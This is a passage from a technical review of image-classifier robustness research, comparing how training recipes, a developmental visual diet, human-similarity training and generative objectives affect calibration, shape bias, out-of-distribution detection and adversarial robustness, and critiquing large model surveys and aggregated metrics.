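The team collected 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, and combined each with 21 detectors. A detector uses the network's output or internal activity to score how familiar a picture is. The simplest uses the network's confidence in its top answer. The eight sets of unfamiliar pictures ranged from classes that resemble those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

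The detection score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly drawn familiar picture as more familiar than a randomly drawn unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 50 percent. The values below are averages over all detectors and test sets.

| Training recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Detection score (%) |
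|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix (blends several altered copies of a picture) | 77.6 | 1.9 | 89.7 |
| Adversarial training with a limit of zero | 75.9 | 3.5 | 88.9 |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.4 | 1.5 | 88.1 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 limit of 0.25 | 74.2 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
| PixMix, 180 passes | 78.2 | 2.2 | 87.3 |
| MixUp (blends two pictures and their labels) | 77.6 | 20.4 | 84.1 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 63.9 | 8.9 | 80.3 |
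| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 78.6 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
| TorchVision 2 (MixUp, CutMix and further techniques) | 80.9 | 41.3 | 74.3 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 54.6 | 13.3 | 70.6 |

Clean accuracy does not predict this ranking. AugMix and MixUp are equally accurate, but MixUp's detection score is more than five points lower and its calibration error is about ten times as large. TorchVision 2 is the most accurate recipe in the table but has the second-lowest detection score.

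Across all 56 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was only 0.04. It was 0.38 among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2 percent), mainly because strong adversarial training lowers both accuracy and detection, and −0.08 among the rest. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but −0.08 is so weak that the evidence for the fall comes mostly from particular recipes, such as CutMix and TorchVision 2. Calibration did not predict detection well either. PixMix had the lowest calibration error in the table but an unremarkable detection score.

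The adversarially trained networks come closest to a controlled experiment, because the series includes one trained with a perturbation limit of zero, which amounts to ordinary training. The effect of adversarial training on calibration depended on its strength. Compared with the ordinary network, mild adversarial training halved the calibration error and lowered detection by one point, while the strongest version made both calibration and detection much worse.

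The comparison is less controlled for the other recipes than the fixed architecture suggests, because Krumpl and colleagues used networks that others had already trained, with one network per recipe and different training lengths. The AugMix network was trained for 180 passes through the data and one of the PixMix networks for 90. AugMix's lead of 0.8 points over the zero-limit network could easily come from chance or training length, but these are much less likely to explain CutMix's deficit of nine points.

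Scores also depend on the detector and on which network it is used with. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 10 percent for the network alone and 7 percent for the detector alone. One detector, ReAct, detects unfamiliar pictures by capping unusually strong activity inside the network. When set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures, it wrongly accepted 17 percent of unfamiliar ones on the original ResNet-50 and 89 percent on TorchVision 2.

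Krumpl and colleagues trace this to MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compressing the networks' internal activity into a narrower range. Detectors that depend on the activity patterns of an ordinary ResNet-50 then stop working. The GRAM detector, which uses statistical relationships between activities throughout the network, scored only 1.7 points lower on average than on the original network. Some of the harm shown in the table for a training recipe therefore comes from a mismatch between network and detector, which a user could reduce by choosing another detector.

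A detector can also flag familiar pictures as unfamiliar because they are difficult to classify. The simplest detector scored 91 percent at separating unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones that the network classified correctly, but only 68 percent when the network had misclassified the familiar ones. GRAM scored 90 percent in both cases. It is therefore better for a clinic that wants to know whether a scan shows something outside the system's training, but it detected the network's mistakes on familiar pictures no better than chance.

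### A developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks benefit from training that mimics this development. They combined decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a schedule that adjusts the blur, contrast and colour of the training images.

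The pictures start out blurred and become sharper as the simulated age increases. The width of the blur, in pixels, depends on visual acuity, written as a fraction such as 20/20:

blur width = 4 × (20/600) × image width / (100 × acuity)

For a picture 224 pixels wide, this gives a blur of about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.

To simulate poor contrast sensitivity, the procedure splits each picture into spatial frequencies and deletes the weak ones. It keeps a frequency only if its power reaches a threshold:

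threshold = strongest power in the picture × β × (1 − contrast sensitivity) / max(age/λ, 1)

Here contrast sensitivity runs from 0 to 1 (its adult peak), β sets how severe the filter is at birth, and λ is the age in months after which the threshold falls faster. With β at 0.0001 and sensitivity at half its peak, the filter for a child younger than λ removes every frequency with less than 1/20,000 of the strongest frequency's power. The third change blends the grey and coloured versions of each picture, and the share of colour grows with age.

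The team trained each network for 300 passes and produced three versions of the diet, which differ mainly in how quickly the network's simulated age increases. DVD-S adds one month per pass and reaches age 25 at the end of training. DVD-B adds two months per pass and reaches that age halfway through, and DVD-P adds four months per pass and reaches it a quarter of the way through. All tests used full-quality images.

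On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday classes, a normally trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 63.0 percent and a shape bias of 0.34. DVD-P raised accuracy to 65.0 percent and shape bias to 0.70. DVD-B raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and DVD-S raised shape bias to 0.90, which is within the human range. DVD-B also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, so the effect is probably not specific to ResNet-50.

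Lu and colleagues ran two controls to help identify the cause. One used the same levels of blur, contrast and colour but shuffled them in time. Over three runs of each version, the network trained in chronological order had the higher shape bias, so the order contributes to shape bias beyond the effect of varied pictures. They did not report the same comparison for corruptions or attacks, so a random mixture of the altered pictures might give much of the robustness.

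The other control used networks trained with every combination of the three changes. Contrast alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, whereas blur alone raised it only to 0.41. All three together gave 0.85. The larger effect of contrast was unexpected because earlier work on developmental training had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues argue that strong low frequencies carry an object's overall form and weak ones carry mostly texture, so deleting the weak ones leaves the shape. Each combination had only one run, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is large compared with the differences normally expected between runs.

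The team tried settings from a grid of 48 combinations on a smaller set of photographs and selected three versions by their accuracy and shape bias. It followed good practice by not retuning them for ecoset, ImageNet or other architectures. However, it appears to have used the same cue-conflict images for both selection and testing, so the exact shape-bias values call for some caution.

DVD-B was also more robust to image corruptions. In a test of 16 corruption types at high severity, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on quality problems such as heavy compression. Higher general ability cannot explain this, because DVD-B is less accurate on clean images. However, the 16 types did not include fog or reduced contrast, where Yin and colleagues found that robustness training does harm.

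With the diet, accuracy rose from 11 to 39 percent under the strongest PGD attack in the main test and from 17 to 40 percent under FGSM. Those attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.001 of the brightness range, about one sixteenth of the 4/255 limit common in robustness research. The results show that the diet makes a network less fragile, but not that the network would withstand an attack of standard strength.

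Lu and colleagues also compared DVD-B with three strengths of adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks did well against tailored attacks and on compressed images. DVD-B was usually better on other corruptions, with about twice the accuracy under strong salt-and-pepper noise, and took less than a quarter of the computing time. An operator would still choose adversarial training to protect against attackers, but would have reason to prefer DVD-B if the concern were dirty lenses and bad weather.

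DVD-S correctly identified abstract shapes hidden in scenes, such as a cat formed by the buildings of a village, in 36 percent of pictures, compared with 9 percent for a standard ResNet-50 and 14 percent for one trained on stylised pictures. This is evidence that the diet improves shape recognition beyond cue-conflict images.

It is less certain how human-like the diet makes a network. As blur increased, DVD-B's accuracy fell in roughly the same way as that of 20 people, but its training included blur. Lu and colleagues did not measure error consistency, so it is not known whether the diet makes networks get the same pictures wrong as people do.

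### Training on human similarity judgments

The diet changes a network's input, while AligNet changes which pictures the network treats as similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues, whose AligNet study appeared in final form in November 2025, started by observing that networks group dog breeds sensibly but often fail to capture broader relations. One standard network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

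The method needs human data only for its teacher, the model that imitates people's odd-one-out choices. The team made the teacher by linearly transforming an existing vision model's internal representation so that the teacher also reproduced people's uncertainty. It matched 61.7 percent of choices in held-out human data, where the noise ceiling was 66.7 percent.

The team then used the teacher to cluster the ImageNet photographs and drew new triplets from the clusters, usually with two related pictures and one more distant one. For each triplet, the teacher gave each picture a probability of being the odd one out, and a student model was trained to match all three probabilities. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a student that gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 picks the same odd one out but is still penalised, because the training penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the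 two sets of probabilities are identical.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the result by collecting new human judgments at three levels. The models improved most on broad comparisons between very different categories, where the original models matched the majority human choice 36 to 57 percent of the time and the adjusted models matched it 66 to 69 percent of the time. People agreed with each other 62 percent of the time. On fine distinctions within a category, most models improved to around 60 percent, but DINOv1, which started at 63 percent, did not improve.

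The adjusted models' uncertainty also became more human-like. People take longer over triplets they find hard, and for broad comparisons the correlation between their response times and the models' uncertainty rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In a further experiment, every participant agreed more often with the adjusted model than with an unaligned baseline when the two models disagreed.

These gains carried over to ordinary tasks. The team fitted a simple classifier to each model's frozen representation. When the classifier had only one labelled picture per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also rose for every model on BREEDS, which tests familiar categories with unfamiliar subgroups (for example, dogs of breeds absent from training), and on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

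Comparing each model with its own earlier version holds the architecture and original training fixed. But the adjusted models also received additional training on ImageNet pictures and learned from a teacher model that was already capable before it was trained on human judgments. Some of the improvement in accuracy could come from the teacher's earlier training. Comparing the adjusted models with models taught by the same teacher before its training on human judgments would separate this effect from the effect of the human data. The better match with people's broad comparisons is easier to attribute to the human data, because the teacher had been trained to imitate those judgments.

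### Varying the mix of generative and discriminative training

Chang Ortega and colleagues changed the training goal itself and kept the network the same. They used joint energy-based models, in which one network both classifies pictures and estimates how plausible they are as pictures. An ordinary classifier computes a raw score for each class and uses only the differences between the scores. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 give the same class probabilities (0.96, 0.02 and 0.02) as scores of 2, −2 and −2. A joint model also uses their overall level:

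plausibility of a picture ∝ sum over classes of exp(score)

This sum is about 20 times as large for the scores of 5, 1 and 1, so the model treats that picture as 20 times as plausible. Generative training raises the plausibility of real pictures and lowers that of pictures the model has made up, while discriminative training raises the probability of the correct label. A single number, α, sets the mix:

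quantity to maximise = α × c × generative fit + (1 − α) × discriminative fit

The factor c rescales the generative part so that both parts have a comparable effect on the network. The team trained versions of the network at 11 values of α, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative), and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

On every benchmark, a mixture came closest to people. The best value was about 0.3 for relying on the parts of a picture that people find informative; 0.5 to 0.6 for gloss, the similarity of image patches, error consistency and cue-conflict images; and 0.8 for matching how people's answers divide on ambiguous pictures. On gloss, the network at 0.5 also did better than both architectures that Storrs and colleagues compared.

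The finding that neither extreme performs best is less impressive on three of the six benchmarks (ambiguous pictures, error consistency and cue-conflict images). At α = 1 the network never learns from labels, so its classifications are arbitrary and it cannot do well on these three, whatever generative training does for its perception. The informative result on them is that adding some generative training improves on a pure classifier. The other three benchmarks test the generative extreme more fairly, because they either do not require trained class labels or use a separately trained readout.

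The best mix for cue-conflict images also depends on the measure. Shape bias kept rising with α, to nearly 0.7 among the better mixtures, so shape bias alone would favour more generative training than the reported optimum. The team judged each network by its distance from the human reference on each benchmark's metrics, which for these images include accuracy as well as shape bias. This presumably explains why the optimum was near the middle.

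The same networks allow an intervention at test time, in which a picture is adjusted in small steps before classification to make it more plausible under the model. With α at 0.3 or above, this weakened the misleading texture and raised shape bias without retraining, but with α at 0 it had almost no effect.

Architecture and data stay fixed along the scale, so this is good evidence that the training goal affects human-likeness. It does not show that any one network is more human-like in general, because the team trained separate sets of networks for ImageNet pictures, small photographs and computer-generated surfaces, and the best α differed between tasks. Most settings had two runs. Even the best mixture had lower error consistency than large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which were trained on much more varied data.

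### Gains, losses and gaps

The experiments used different networks, images and baselines, so their numbers should not be ranked together. The table below gives only the direction of each effect relative to the comparison network in the same experiment. A dash means that the experiments' main results do not include that combination.

| Intervention | Clean accuracy | Altered or shifted pictures | Attacks | Calibration | Detecting unfamiliar pictures | Shape bias | Agreement with people |
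|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | – | Gain on fine-detail corruptions, loss on fog and contrast | – | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial training | Loss, larger when strong | Gain on some corruptions, loss on fog and contrast | Gain | Gain when mild, loss when strong | Small loss when mild, large when strong | Gain | Gain in error consistency, partly due to accuracy |
| AugMix | Gain | – | – | Gain | Little change | – | – |
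| PixMix | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain in 2022, little change in 2026 | – | – |
| MixUp and CutMix | Gain | – | – | Loss | Loss, depending on the detector | – | – |
| Developmental diet (DVD-B) | Small loss | Gain; fog and contrast untested | Gain against weak attacks | – | – | Gain | Similar accuracy under blur; individual errors untested |
| AligNet | Gain in most one-picture tests | Gain on unfamiliar subgroups and ImageNet-A | – | – | – | – | Gain in similarity judgments and uncertainty |
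| Some generative training | – | – | – | – | – | Gain | Gain on six benchmarks, with different best mixes |

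## Surveys of hundreds of existing models

Training experiments are expensive, so each one covers only a few interventions. A survey tests models that other teams have already trained and published. It can include hundreds of them, but it cannot control how they differ.

The survey of 326 public ImageNet models by Hesse and colleagues is one of the largest. It covers nine properties of these models, including the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which roughly indicates the computing resources needed to run the network.

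### Eleven matched pairs for adversarial training

Hesse and colleagues judged a training method by selecting networks that exist both with and without it and comparing the average scores of the two groups. They found 11 such pairs for adversarial training. Two standard networks appear in two pairs each, because two teams had each published adversarially trained versions of both.

| Property | Standard | Adversarially trained | p-value |
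|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | Below 0.05 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 | 0.52 | Below 0.05 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.2 or more |
| Robustness to new domains | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.2 or more |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.2 or more |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | Below 0.05 |

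A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect. Most researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but the paper gives one asterisk to anything below 0.2, two below 0.1 and three below 0.05. If a method had no effect, about one comparison in five would get at least one asterisk. The evidence is therefore strong for accuracy, adversarial robustness and shape bias, weaker for class balance, and weak for calibration.

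Hesse and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to new domains, although that difference isn't marked as statistically significant. Their score divides accuracy on new domains by clean accuracy, which fell with adversarial training. Multiplying each network's score by its clean accuracy shows that average accuracy on new domains dropped from about 50 to 47 percent. The scores can also differ widely between similar networks. Two adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, have almost the same clean accuracy and adversarial robustness, but one scores 0.49 on new domains and the other 0.86.

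Comparing pairs of models with the same architecture does not control for other differences in training. The teams that published the adversarially trained versions may also have used different augmentation or trained for longer, and these comparisons cannot separate those effects from the effect of adversarial training.

### Does adversarial training help or harm calibration?

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues reported in *Robust Models Are Less Over-Confident* (2022) that adversarial training improved calibration. Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison on three ResNets and got the same result, with an average expected calibration error of 0.27 for the standard networks and 0.09 for the adversarially trained ones. They concluded that the improvement holds for a small group of similar networks but reverses in a broader group.

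The individual scores in the survey suggest that the effect of adversarial training on calibration differs by architecture. In the eight convolutional pairs, the average calibration error was 0.0064 both with and without adversarial training. In the three transformer pairs, it rose from 0.0036 to 0.0079 with adversarial training, which accounts for the entire increase in the table. Three pairs are too few to establish either that transformers react differently or that adversarial training harms calibration in general.

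The ResNet results in the main survey conflict with those in the repeat of the earlier study, and the reason is unclear. In the survey, the standard ResNet-50 has a lower calibration error than its adversarially trained counterpart (0.0021 against 0.0037), and so does the standard Wide ResNet-50-2 (0.0023 against 0.0027). In the repeat, the standard versions of both architectures did much worse than the adversarially trained ones. The repeat used expected calibration error alone, while the survey combines it with the adaptive version.

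The choice of standard network may matter more. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training was worse calibrated than an ordinarily trained one, but far better calibrated than one trained with the newer TorchVision 2 recipe, which had a calibration error of 41 percent. An average of 27 percent is far too high for three ordinarily trained ResNets, but it would make sense if some of the three were trained with the newer recipe. The two findings would then differ because they were based on different standard networks.

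### Modern recipes that seem to resist attacks

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou published three training recipes in 2021, A1, A2 and A3, which combine stronger augmentation, a different training objective and newer optimisation methods. The recipes run for 600, 300 and 100 passes through the data, and none uses attacked pictures. Hesse and colleagues found that, across 19 architectures, A1 raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47, almost as high as the average for adversarial training, but lowered corruption robustness from 0.50 to 0.06.

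They suggest that the recipes move the decision boundaries further from the training pictures, so that small changes to a picture no longer cross a boundary, but also make the network fit those pictures too closely. However, the gain almost disappeared when the team repeated the test with AutoAttack, as reported in the paper's appendix.

| Training | Score under FGSM and PGD | Score under AutoAttack |
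|---|---|---|
| Standard networks in the A1 comparison | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1 recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Standard networks in the adversarial training comparison | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A1's results are more likely due to gradient masking than to the boundaries moving away, which should have helped against AutoAttack too. FGSM and PGD use the gradient to work out how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. If training leaves the gradient very small or misleading, these attacks fail even though a damaging change exists nearby. AutoAttack can find such changes because it also includes an attack that doesn't need gradients.

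Adversarially trained networks scored higher under AutoAttack than under the two simpler attacks, presumably because AutoAttack was limited to smaller changes. If so, the A1 networks collapsed even under those smaller changes.

Hesse and colleagues kept FGSM and PGD for their main results because AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly every standard network to almost zero, which makes those networks hard to rank. This choice is reasonable for ranking them, but it makes the main table misleading about A1.

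The fall in corruption robustness may also be partly an error. ResNet-50 trained with A1 has a clean accuracy of 80 percent and a ratio of 0.05, which implies an accuracy of only 4 percent averaged over all corruptions, including the mildest. The original ResNet-50 averages about 39 percent. Some networks trained without these recipes have equally strange scores. RegNet-Y 4GF has a ratio of 0.02, while the larger RegNet-Y 8GF has 0.57 and almost the same clean accuracy. A fault in the test, such as preparing the pictures incorrectly for certain networks, could produce this pattern. Rerunning a few of the affected networks on mild corruptions would show whether the test was at fault.

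The paper's conclusion about semi-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures as well as labelled ones, also depends on similar scores. Hesse and colleagues report that this training harms corruption robustness, with the average score falling from 0.58 to 0.45 over 13 pairs. In the eight pairs of EfficientNets, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.69. The reported harm comes from the other five pairs, where it fell from about 0.53 to 0.07.

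### More data, unlabelled pictures and captions

The survey also compared networks by their training data. ImageNet-21k is much larger than the usual ImageNet training set. After self-supervised learning, researchers either train only a final classification layer or fine-tune the whole network. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from captioned images.

| Change | Pairs | Accuracy | New domains | Calibration error | Class balance | Shape bias |
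|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, convolutional networks | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| ImageNet-21k, transformers | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.39 → 0.42 |
| Self-supervised, final layer only | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Self-supervised, fully fine-tuned | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
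| Vision-language training | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.35 → 0.56 |

More training data improved most properties. Self-supervised learning did too, but only with full fine-tuning. Among the 14 convolutional networks, the larger dataset raised the average score on new domains from 0.63 to 0.73 for eleven and lowered it from 0.50 to 0.14 for the other three, all versions of EfficientNetV2, so the average across all 14 barely changed.

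Vision-language models had a ratio of 1.00 on new domains, so they were about as accurate on drawings, silhouettes and similar images as on ordinary photographs. Their web training data probably contained many such images. Hesse and colleagues think the training data cannot fully explain the result, because the best vision-language model reached 87 percent on new domains, while the best other model trained on a huge collection reached only 79 percent.

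The high class balance scores of vision-language models may partly reflect low confidence rather than even accuracy across classes. The score combines balance in accuracy with balance in confidence, and a model with very low confidence in every prediction has nearly perfect balance in confidence but poor calibration. If the accuracy part were 0.81 and the confidence part 1, the combined score would be √(0.81 × 1) = 0.90, which is the average for these models. Their calibration error is almost eight times that of the standard networks, which fits this explanation.

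### What a correlation across models can't show

Hesse and colleagues also ranked all 326 models on each property and correlated the rankings. Adversarial robustness had almost no correlation with corruption robustness (0.01) or with robustness to new domains (−0.08), and neither value was significant. This was surprising because Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had found that these kinds of robustness rise together. When Hesse and colleagues used a set of models similar to the one in that study, they found correlations of 0.65 and 0.69.

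The result is near zero partly because opposite trends in different groups of models cancel out. Among transformers, adversarial robustness rises with the other two kinds of robustness. It falls as they rise only among convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet set. This group includes all 57 networks trained with A1, A2 or A3, whose adversarial scores are inflated and whose corruption scores may be wrong. Leaving those networks out might well produce a positive correlation, so the survey is poor evidence that the kinds of robustness are unrelated.

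Even a reliable correlation would not show what an intervention does. Accuracy and adversarial robustness have a positive correlation of 0.44 across the 326 models, but in the matched pairs adversarial training raised robustness and lowered accuracy. The positive correlation could come from other differences between the models, such as better architectures or pretraining, that improve both scores.

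The choice of which models to publish can also create a correlation. A team has little reason to release a network with poor accuracy unless it is good at something else, such as resisting attacks. Low accuracy may therefore be correlated with high robustness among published networks, even if the two are unrelated among all the networks that teams train.

The models are not independent either. The survey includes over a dozen versions of ResNet-50, and many other networks differ from another in the survey only in size. A p-value calculated as if all 326 models were independent will be too small. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) removes differences in architecture by comparing 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training, although each training recipe can still change several things at once.

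### Are human-like models harder to attack?

Models that resemble people might also resist tiny pixel changes as people do. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 models from Brain-Score, using its 106 neural, behavioural and engineering benchmarks. The neural benchmarks compare a network's activity with recordings from primate visual cortex, the behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and the engineering ones measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures.

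The team attacked each model with AutoAttack at perturbation limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The usual limit of 4/255 is much larger and would have reduced most of the models' accuracy to zero, leaving no variation among them to correlate.

Average scores predicted robustness poorly. The neural average explained at most 13 percent of the variation in accuracy under attack, and the engineering average at most 27 percent. The behavioural average explained 7 percent at the weakest limit and had no significant relationship with robustness at the other two.

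Correlations for individual benchmarks varied much more, from clearly negative to strongly positive. Those for neural benchmarks tended to be positive and to persist as the attack got stronger. Many behavioural benchmarks had negative correlations at the two higher limits, so models that matched people better on them tended to be easier to attack. Engineering benchmarks were among both the most negative and the most positive.

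The six benchmarks with the strongest positive correlations all involve texture. Some measure how well a network predicts the responses of neurons in the early visual areas V1 and V2 to textured images. Others use cue-conflict images and give a higher score for choosing the shape over the texture, so their positive correlations mean that networks that rely less on texture tend to be safer. Hoak and colleagues describe all six as measuring selectivity for texture, which could give the opposite impression.

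The cue-conflict result fits Gavrikov and colleagues' spatial-frequency explanation. But adversarial training raises both shape bias and robustness to attacks, so even a few adversarially trained networks among the 118 could produce much of the correlation. Hesse and colleagues' larger survey, which used simpler attacks, found a correlation of only 0.17 between shape bias and adversarial robustness. Repeating the analysis of the 118 networks without any that were adversarially trained would show whether shape bias predicts robustness on its own.

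The result also depends on which models the team could test. Brain-Score lists 434, but only 197 were publicly available. Of those, 72 failed to load or did not work with ImageNet, and the team removed seven VOneNets because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. VOneNets have a first stage that imitates area V1. Earlier work had presented them as more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that gradient masking had exaggerated that robustness. Removing them was sensible, but it excluded a group of networks built specifically to resemble the brain.

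### Combining nine scores into one

A user choosing a model needs some way to weigh its strengths and weaknesses. Hesse and colleagues propose the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy), which measures how far a model is above or below a typical one. For each property, they subtract the mean over the surveyed models and divide by the standard deviation, after leaving out the top and bottom tenth of the models when calculating both. They then take a weighted average:

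QUBA = sum of (weight × standardised score) / sum of weights

The three kinds of robustness each have a weight of 1/3, object focus and shape bias each have 1/2, and the other four properties each have 1. Calibration error and parameter count change sign because lower values are better. The calculation for ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer, follows.

| Property | ViT-B/16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised score | Weight |
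|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 1/3 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 1/3 |
| Robustness to new domains | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 1/3 |
| Calibration error | 0.0034 | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Class balance | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1/2 |
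| Shape bias | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 1/2 |
| Parameters (millions) | 86 | 55 | 43 | −0.72 | 1 |

The weighted scores add up to 1.22 and the weights to 6, so ViT-B/16 has a QUBA score of 0.20. This is slightly better than a typical model's score and ranks it 124th of 326. The original ResNet-50, which much robustness research depends on, scores −0.31 and ranks 214th.

With these weights, EVA02-B, a transformer pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned, scores highest, at 1.08. Hiera-B-Plus, another transformer, is second with 1.03. If class balance counts double, the Hiera family ranks first. Hiera-B-Plus has a class balance of 0.93, 0.15 above the mean, while EVA02-B is only 0.05 above it, so the extra weight helps Hiera-B-Plus about three times as much.

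A user with plenty of computing power might ignore the parameter count. The fine-tuned large version of DINOv2 has a QUBA score of 0.52, mostly because of its 310 million parameters. Without the penalty for parameter count, its score rises to about 1.8, ahead of EVA02-B at about 1.4.

The choice of test can have the same effect as the choice of weights. When AutoAttack replaces FGSM and PGD, the top five models are all adversarially trained. Most networks score so close to zero under AutoAttack that the standard deviation is only 0.03. The new winner, a version of ConvNeXt-B, scores 0.72, more than 20 standard deviations above the mean of 0.04. Even with a weight of 1/3, this score contributes about 1.3 of the model's total of 1.45.

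Hesse and colleagues checked whether the ranking depends on which models they surveyed. They recalculated the means and standard deviations from random samples of 100 models, and the rankings stayed almost the same (an average correlation of 0.97). The ranking still depends on the tests and weights, which users need to choose to suit their own purpose.

### The best model on average can be worse for most cases

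QUBA averages over properties, each of which is an average over pictures. Across many datasets, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Taori and colleagues rely on this pattern to test whether an intervention is useful. In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues found exceptions on several real-world datasets, where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data.

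Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether similar reversals exist inside datasets that follow the line overall. For each dataset they trained hundreds or thousands of models on data from some sources, such as four collections of chest X-rays, and tested them on data from another. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searched the new data for a subset on which the usual pattern reverses:

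quantity to minimise = correlation between familiar accuracy and subset accuracy + λ × (target size − subset size)²

The team calculated the correlation across models, and λ controls how strictly the subset must match the target size. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal.

| Task | Models trained | Largest subset with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 6% |
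| Animals at a new camera location (Terra Incognita) | 2,980 | 25% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 4 (Camelyon) | 944 | 25% |
| Objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 4,200 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 5 (Camelyon) | 944 | 40% |
| Toxic comments about other groups (CivilComments) | 710 | 50% |
| Abnormal chest X-rays from another hospital system | 1,800 | 75% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new data and −0.60 on the selected subset. A hospital that chose the most accurate model could therefore get one that tends to do worse for most of its patients.

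In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT News article by Jarvis (2026), senior researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. The paper's criterion is less demanding. A correlation of −0.3 means that more accurate models tend to do somewhat worse on the subset, but the best model overall need not be the worst there.

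With only two models, finding a subset on which the better one loses would be trivial. Suppose model A classifies 80 of 100 X-rays correctly and model B classifies 70 correctly. Both are right on 60, only A on 20, only B on 10, and neither on 10. Removing 11 of the 20 that only A classifies correctly leaves 89 X-rays, on which B is ahead by 70 to 69.

Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this kind of result by selecting the subset with one group of models and testing it on others. The reversal persisted. It was weaker, but still present, in a further test on the chest X-rays in which the two groups came from different architecture families. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the pictures that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

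The likely cause is shortcuts the models learned, which Salaudeen and colleagues call spurious correlations. In the camera-trap data, for example, the selected pictures included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rest looked more like the centred, daylight pictures in the training set. A model that relies heavily on daylight features could do very well on the familiar pictures and badly on the infrared ones.

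The patients in the chest X-ray subset are harder to characterize. Certain conditions of the lining around the lungs appear in 68 percent of the subset, compared with 61 percent of all the new X-rays, and the subset also differs in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences can only be modest because the subset contains about three quarters of the patients. A hospital could not use them to predict which individual patients the model would fail on.

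The models in this study differed in architecture, starting weights and training settings, so the study does not show which robustness interventions cause or prevent such reversals. However, Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets, so a team that reports a gain in average accuracy on one of these datasets can check whether the gain extends to the pictures where more accurate models tend to do worse.

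## How conclusions change with the analysis and the test conditions

How an evaluator runs the test and analyses the answers can also change which of two models looks better. Researchers have re-analysed the model-vs-human benchmark and found that some of its rankings are uncertain and others reverse as the pictures get harder. One team made a model score as much more human-like by blurring the pictures it received, without changing the model.

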